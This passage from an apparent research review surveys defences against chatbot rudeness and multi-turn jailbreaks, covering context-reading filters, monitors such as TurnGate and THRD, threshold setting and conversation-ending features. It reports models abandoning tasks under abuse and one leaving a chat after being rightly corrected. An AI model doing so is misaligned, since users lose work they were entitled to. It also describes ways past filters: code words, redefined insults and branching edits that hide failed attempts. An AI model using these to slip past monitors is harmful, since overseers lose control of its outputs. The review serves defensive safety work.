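Jiang and colleagues include hate speech among their 14 categories of harm, but acknowledge that it fits their attack badly, because the attacker asks for someone else's plan and a plan to say a swear word makes little sense. In some other categories that call for words or opinions, such as discrimination, models often produced a harmless plan for researching the topic. The results after training combine all the categories, so the fall in the attack's success rate can't show whether the model became less willing to write abuse.

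No study covered here trained a current chatbot on long hostile conversations and then measured the chatbot's own rudeness. A model that has learned to refuse a harmful request at turn 5 may still answer an insult with sarcasm at turn 20. Training on whole conversations may still help, since DIAL's steering lasted longer after training with earlier turns, and training on the Bot-Adversarial conversations made older chatbots less offensive.

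The preferred replies would also have to change, because refusing to continue is a poor answer to an angry user who wants working code, even after a string of insults. Many models in Guey and colleagues' test with abusive users had already stopped working on the task by the fifth turn, and more training on refusals could make this worse. A suitable preference pair would contain a hostile history and two replies that fix the code, one civil and one contemptuous. The model would then learn to change its tone without giving up the task.

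Training on future rewards could help here too. A reply that calms the user at turn 5 would earn credit for a civil exchange at turn 10, while a defensive reply that started an argument would lose that credit. The reward would also have to include finishing the task, because otherwise the chatbot could avoid being rude by ending every tense conversation.

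## Can filters and monitors that read the whole conversation close the gap?

A filter is a separate program that checks a conversation and can block a reply before the user receives it, so it can stop a failure that the chatbot's training didn't prevent. A filter that reads only the reply should catch an open insult as easily at turn 20 as at turn 1. A filter also has to read the earlier turns to catch sarcasm or agreement with a hateful remark. Some filters that read the whole conversation have sharply reduced successful jailbreaks, but others missed almost every attack. The published systems below were tested on harmful requests, so we can't tell from their results how well a similar filter would catch insults.

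### What each kind of filter can catch

Developers can give a filter the user's latest message, the chatbot's reply, or the whole conversation including the reply. The next table compares these designs on invented cases.

| Case | Latest user message only | Reply only | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a long quarrel, the user types "Well?" and the chatbot replies "Fix it yourself, idiot." | Misses it | Catches it | Should catch it |
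| The user deletes a working formula by mistake, and the chatbot replies "Superb work, as always." | Misses it | Misses it | Can catch it |
| The user writes that everyone from the next town is a thief, and the chatbot replies "So true." | Can catch the user's remark | Misses it | Can catch it |
| The user asks how to answer a boss who called them a lazy idiot, and the chatbot's polite advice repeats the phrase. | May raise a false alarm | May raise a false alarm | Can let it through |
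| The user calls the chatbot stupid, and the chatbot politely fixes the problem. | May raise a false alarm | Lets it through | Should let it through |

A reply-only filter scores the reply alone, so it gives the same reply the same score, whatever came before it. But the earlier conversation can change what the reply means. If a user establishes early on that "teapot" means "idiot", the chatbot can later call a colleague a teapot without the filter detecting the insult.

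A filter on the whole conversation computes f(H, q, r), where H is the history, q the latest message and r the reply. It can use the history to interpret the teapot remark, but a misleading history, such as one where the user claims to be rehearsing a comedy sketch, can lower its score. Long histories may also cause false alarms, since *"You" Is Not Toxic* found that language models flagged harmless comments more often deeper in a discussion. In early work on chatbots, giving classifiers the previous messages improved them only modestly.

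A developer could run both filters and block a reply if either one flags it. Open insults would then still have to get past the reply-only filter, which the history can't influence. But this would cause more false alarms. If each filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, the pair will flag between 1% and 2%, depending on how often they make the same mistakes.

### Anthropic's filters for replies in context

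Anthropic used to protect some of its Claude models with one filter that read the user's input and another that read only the reply. Testers got past the reply filter by having the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for dangerous chemicals. The company then tried an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the reply together with the conversation while the model is still writing.

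*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compared four versions of the system. Testers looked for jailbreaks that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got detailed answers to more than five of the questions.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Test queries | Computing cost, relative to the old system | Real queries refused |
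|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and reply filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Testers found 0.009 high-risk jailbreaks per thousand queries with one exchange classifier, about half the 0.019 they found with the old filters. But the counts are small. If the two systems were equally secure, a gap at least this large in the classifier's favour would still arise by chance about 25% of the time. Together, the three newer systems had 8 high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, which is stronger evidence of an improvement. The comparison is still imperfect because the systems protected different Claude models and the testers' rewards changed.

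These testers could adapt their attacks to what they saw, and they spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. None of them found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions, and neither did the paid testers who attacked the two classifiers in sequence. Experts outside that programme did find such jailbreaks, using automated tools and considerable effort.

The final system needs little extra compute because its first stage is a probe that reads internal states the model already produces. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines their scores. Developers could train the same kind of system on insults, but two features might cause problems.

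The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that a single misleading token doesn't block a harmless reply. During training, the average covers 16 tokens. Suppose one token is an insult with a score of 8 and the other fifteen score −2, where anything above 0 means "probably harmful". The average is (8 − 30) / 16, or about −1.4, so the probe could miss a one-word insult. Averaging would be much less likely to hide a long set of instructions for making a weapon.

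The other problem is that the conversation can change the model's internal states. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a probe on single exchanges, and it tended to classify harmful replies as harmless when they came at the end of a gradual attack. A probe for toxicity would therefore need training examples from long conversations, including hostile ones.

### TurnGate and the turn that completes an attack

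TurnGate, the monitor whose training rewards Wei and colleagues later shortened, tries to block a conversation at the turn where it becomes dangerous. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the first turn at which the conversation, including the chatbot's pending reply, contains enough information to achieve the harmful goal. Blocking earlier may interrupt someone with an innocent purpose, but after that turn the user already has the information.

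This definition depends partly on the chatbot's reply. Someone planning a phishing attack might ask how to build a convincing banking site, but a reply that gives only general security advice wouldn't complete the attack. A monitor that reads only the user's messages can't detect whether the reply completed it.

To train and test TurnGate, Shen and colleagues generated 8,000 harmful conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity and 8,000 harmless ones on similar subjects. The table shows how several monitors performed on conversations held back from training. An attack counts as missed if the monitor hadn't blocked it by the dangerous turn.

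| Monitor | What it reads | Harmless conversations left alone | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, instructed to look for malicious intent | User messages only | 64.8% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.2, instructed to judge the conversation | Everything | 82.6% | 78.7% |
| Llama Guard | Everything | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-4B without special training | Everything | 75.3% | 70.8% |
| TurnGate, a trained version of Qwen3-4B | Everything | 83.4% | 17.7% |

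More context didn't guarantee better detection. GPT-5.2 missed far more attacks when it read the whole conversation than when it read only the user's messages, though it also interrupted fewer harmless conversations. Its instructions also differed, so the extra text may not explain the change. The two versions of Qwen3-4B offer a more informative comparison because they received the same information. Training cut missed attacks from 70.8% to 17.7% and also reduced false alarms.

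TurnGate's timing was less impressive. It blocked 41.4% of attacks at the right turn and another 40.9% too early. It also interrupted 16.6% of the harmless conversations, although these were deliberately difficult. TurnGate allowed one in which a student asked about the sociology of drug trafficking, but three other monitors each blocked that conversation at a different turn.

Shen and colleagues also tested TurnGate against an attacker that changed course whenever the monitor blocked it. The attack succeeded for 26% of goals with one round of five attempts and for nearly 68% with five rounds, so TurnGate did not stop a persistent attacker. It did make attacks harder than the best competing monitor, which let the attack succeed for about 77% of goals after five rounds.

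Training TurnGate on one subject carried over only partly to another. A version trained on chemistry missed 50.3% of cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% for a version trained on cybersecurity. Insults differ from both subjects much more than the two subjects differ from each other, so a developer would need new training data for toxicity. The developer would also have to redefine the dangerous turn, because an insult usually arrives complete in one reply. TurnGate has only 4 billion weights, and its developers describe the added delay as negligible, so a toxicity monitor of that size could be practical.

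### Running scores and written reasoning

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, built a monitor that needs no training. They instruct a language model to do three jobs. It rates the latest message from 1 to 5, judges whether the conversation is heading towards harm, and checks whether the previous reply might have helped an attacker. The program combines the results into a risk score:

F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × Ω

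R is the rating of the latest message, and Ω is larger when the earlier conversation looks suspicious. The factor in brackets reduces Ω's influence when the latest message is already alarming. If Ω is 2, a message rated 3 scores 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, which is above the refusal threshold of 3.5. Without the suspicious history it would score 3, and the model would answer with extra caution. The program also adds a penalty if the score hasn't fallen over three turns.

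A simple average can hide a single toxic reply in a long conversation. If nineteen replies have a toxicity score of 0.05 and the twentieth scores 0.9, the average is only about 0.09. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites an analysis against using simple averages. THRD's way of combining scores avoids this weakness because the latest message always counts in full.

*TRACE*, by contrast, trains the chatbot itself to examine the conversation before every reply. The chatbot lists signs of manipulation, such as gradual escalation or claims of authority. It writes the best innocent explanation and the best malicious one, rates how plausible each is, and then decides whether to answer fully, answer with limits or refuse. Considering both explanations is meant to stop the chatbot from refusing just because a subject is sensitive.

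| | THRD, with Llama-3-8B | TRACE, with Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Success of X-Teaming | 86.7% → 1.6% | 90.8% → 20.8% |
| Effect on harmless questions from XSTest | Refusals rose from 16.0% to 18.8% | Full answers rose from 92.8% to 93.6% |
| Added cost | About 22 seconds per turn | On average, 251 extra tokens per harmless turn and 521 per turn under attack |

THRD reports a lower attack success rate than *TRACE*, but the rates don't show which defence is better because the two groups used different judges, harmful goals and settings. Across seven attacks, *TRACE* reports an average success rate of 14.5%, compared with 74.9% without a defence. The rates were 20.0% and 19.2% for two attacks that weren't used in training, so the defence kept much of its effect on unfamiliar attacks. A version of Llama Guard adapted for conversations only reduced the average to 55.1%.

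Both defences became more active as attacks progressed. TRACE found signs of manipulation in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns. THRD first refused at turn 2 or later in over 70% of attacks, which supports reading more than the opening message. But the order of the earlier messages made little difference. When Ma and colleagues shuffled the history, the success rate of another attack rose only from 0.7% to 1.3% on one model and from 0.8% to 1.2% on the other.

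The attackers in these tests could respond to refusals, but they weren't designed to defeat THRD or TRACE. Both papers acknowledge that an attacker who knew how the defence worked might get around it. For instance, someone who knew TRACE's list of warning signs could avoid them, or try to manipulate the written reasoning.

THRD is also limited against toxic language because it checks each reply only after sending it and uses the result at the next turn. This can still stop an attacker who needs several replies to reach a goal, but if the chatbot insults someone at turn 12, the user will read the insult before THRD can act on it.

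### Choosing a threshold

Every filter needs a threshold, and developers usually choose one by trial and error. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) offers a way to choose it with a statistical guarantee. The program scores the conversation after every turn and ends it when the score crosses the threshold. To set the threshold, developers collect n attacks, note when each one succeeds, and find the least strict value that stops at least (n + 1)γ of them before they succeed. The program will then stop a new attack of the same kind before it succeeds with a probability of at least γ.

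With 99 example attacks and γ at 0.95, the threshold must stop 100 × 0.95 = 95 of them. With only 50 examples and γ at 0.99, it would have to stop 51 × 0.99 = 50.49 of the 50, which is impossible, so the program can meet the guarantee only by ending every conversation. A 99% guarantee needs at least 99 examples, which may be hard to collect if modern chatbots rarely insult their users.

The guarantee holds even when attackers adapt during a conversation, as long as the attackers in the examples did so too. It no longer holds if people study the filter and invent a different kind of attack. It also puts no limit on false alarms, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because ending every conversation at the start would satisfy it. A filter with a poor score could therefore meet the guarantee but stop so many harmless conversations that it would be useless to ordinary users.

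### False alarms on upset users, quotations and fiction

Even an accurate filter raises mostly false alarms when toxic replies are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 replies are toxic, and a filter catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will flag 90 toxic replies and 999 harmless ones, so about 92% of its alarms will be false.

These errors will affect some users more than others. Someone who reports harassment has to quote it, and a novelist may need a villain who makes threats. Cunningham and colleagues' final system refused only 0.05% of real queries, but few people ask about weapons of mass destruction. Swearing, quarrels and violent stories are much more common, so a toxicity filter would probably refuse a larger share. The Cunningham team's probe also raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests than a separate classifier did, which suggests that people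 with legitimate interests close to the forbidden subject are more likely to be flagged by mistake.

Reading the whole conversation should help with quotations, because the filter can check who said the words first. It helps less with fiction, since attackers also ask for stories. TRACE's warning signs include hypothetical or fictional framing and emotional pressure, such as distress or urgency, which a user who is really upset might also show. TRACE rarely found warning signs in harmless conversations, but those conversations avoided sensitive subjects, and its tests of over-refusal used single messages. Neither test included an angry person with an ordinary problem.

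How much a false alarm matters depends on what the program does next. In Shen and colleagues' tests, a block ended the conversation. THRD refuses every later message once it has refused one. This rule helped against attackers, since removing it raised X-Teaming's success rate from 1.6% to 5.2%. But a user whose harmless message triggered a refusal would have to start a new conversation.

Developers can handle toxic language more gently, because a chatbot can fix code without insulting anyone. When a filter flags a draft, the program can discard it and have the model write another, as Self-Examination does. A false alarm then only delays the reply briefly. But if the filter catches only open insults, repeated redrafting may favor sarcastic replies, so developers should check the replies that pass the filter.

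### Dropping old turns and restating instructions

A developer can also change what the model reads. If a hostile history makes a chatbot ruder, removing old messages should help. A summary could keep the facts of the problem and leave out the insults. For example, "The formula fails on blank cells, and the user has tried two fixes" contains what the chatbot needs to continue. None of the systems described here was tested this way against toxic language.

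For harmful requests, there is evidence that dropping old turns can backfire. Wei and colleagues had already found in their replays that an attack often doesn't need its earliest messages. In a further experiment, they gave attackers five more turns after their first five had failed. Some attackers continued the full conversation, while others went back to its most promising point and kept only the messages needed to reach it.

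X-Teaming's success rate across six models rose by an average of 8.8 percentage points with the full history and 17.4 points with the shortened history. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the final rates were 22.0% and 33.9%. Wei and colleagues conclude that unneeded history can hinder an attacker. One possible reason is that a failed conversation contains refusals, which can lead to more refusals. But the attacker chose what to remove and needed extra replays to find the shortest useful history. A program that dropped old turns automatically might help attackers less, or not at all.

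Summaries didn't help filters either. When Shen and colleagues had a small model summarise each conversation before Llama Guard judged it, the filter still missed 99.0% of attacks. Qwen Guard's miss rate rose slightly, from 78.8% to 81.5%. A summary that leaves out tone would be even less useful to a filter meant to detect sarcasm.

Restating instructions has a clearer measured effect. *TRACE* tests a conversational version of Self-Reminder, which reminds the model to behave responsibly. The average success rate of the seven attacks fell from 74.9% to 44.0%, but the model also fully answered fewer harmless but sensitive requests (61.1%, down from 93.0%). A reminder to be polite might affect harmless requests less, because it wouldn't tell the model to avoid any subject. Repeating an instruction in every message also helped in the *DIAL* tests.

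*PAST2HARM* (2026), a study of attacks on models that process images as well as text, proposes repeating the system prompt and limiting the length of conversations, but reports no measurements of how well either works. In its results, harm peaked at around the sixth turn and then declined, and some models began producing arguments against the harmful request. A ten-turn limit would therefore allow the most harmful turns of such a conversation and cut off only later, safer ones. A five-turn limit might work better, but it would interrupt many ordinary tasks, as Microsoft's limit on Bing chats did.

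Any reset also makes an already annoyed user explain the problem again, and the chatbot may suggest a fix that has already failed. A filter that discards one bad draft avoids this because it keeps the rest of the conversation.

### Letting the model end the conversation

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer apps. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes this as a last resort when a user persists with abuse or harmful requests and several attempts to redirect them have failed. Claude can also end a chat if the user asks. Anthropic instructs it not to end a chat when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

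The company introduced the feature mainly in case Claude has interests of its own that abuse could harm, and gave no figures for its effect on toxic replies. The effect may be small, because by the time Claude can end a chat, it has answered many hostile messages, and any of those answers could have contained an insult. The user can also start a new chat immediately, or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

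Editing can also make attacks harder for monitors to detect. Someone can try ten versions of a message and continue from the one that works, leaving nine failures in abandoned branches. A filter meant to read the whole conversation may read only the current branch, which can look like a first attempt. Li and colleagues point out that detecting this kind of attack may require a monitor to link the branches.

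Models may also leave conversations that aren't abusive. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) had three models continue recorded conversations and gave them a way to leave. The models left 0.28% to 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and method. After allowing for errors and for earlier replies written by other models, the researchers estimated a rate of 0.06% to 7% in real use. One method asked the model whether it wanted to leave, and about 22% of the exits it recorded were false.

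Chatbots that could end a conversation did so in response to abusive users, but also because of role play, and one model sometimes left after a user had correctly pointed out its mistake. Ensign and colleagues note that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had been instructed to stop responding during a confrontation, drew complaints that it ended chats too often.
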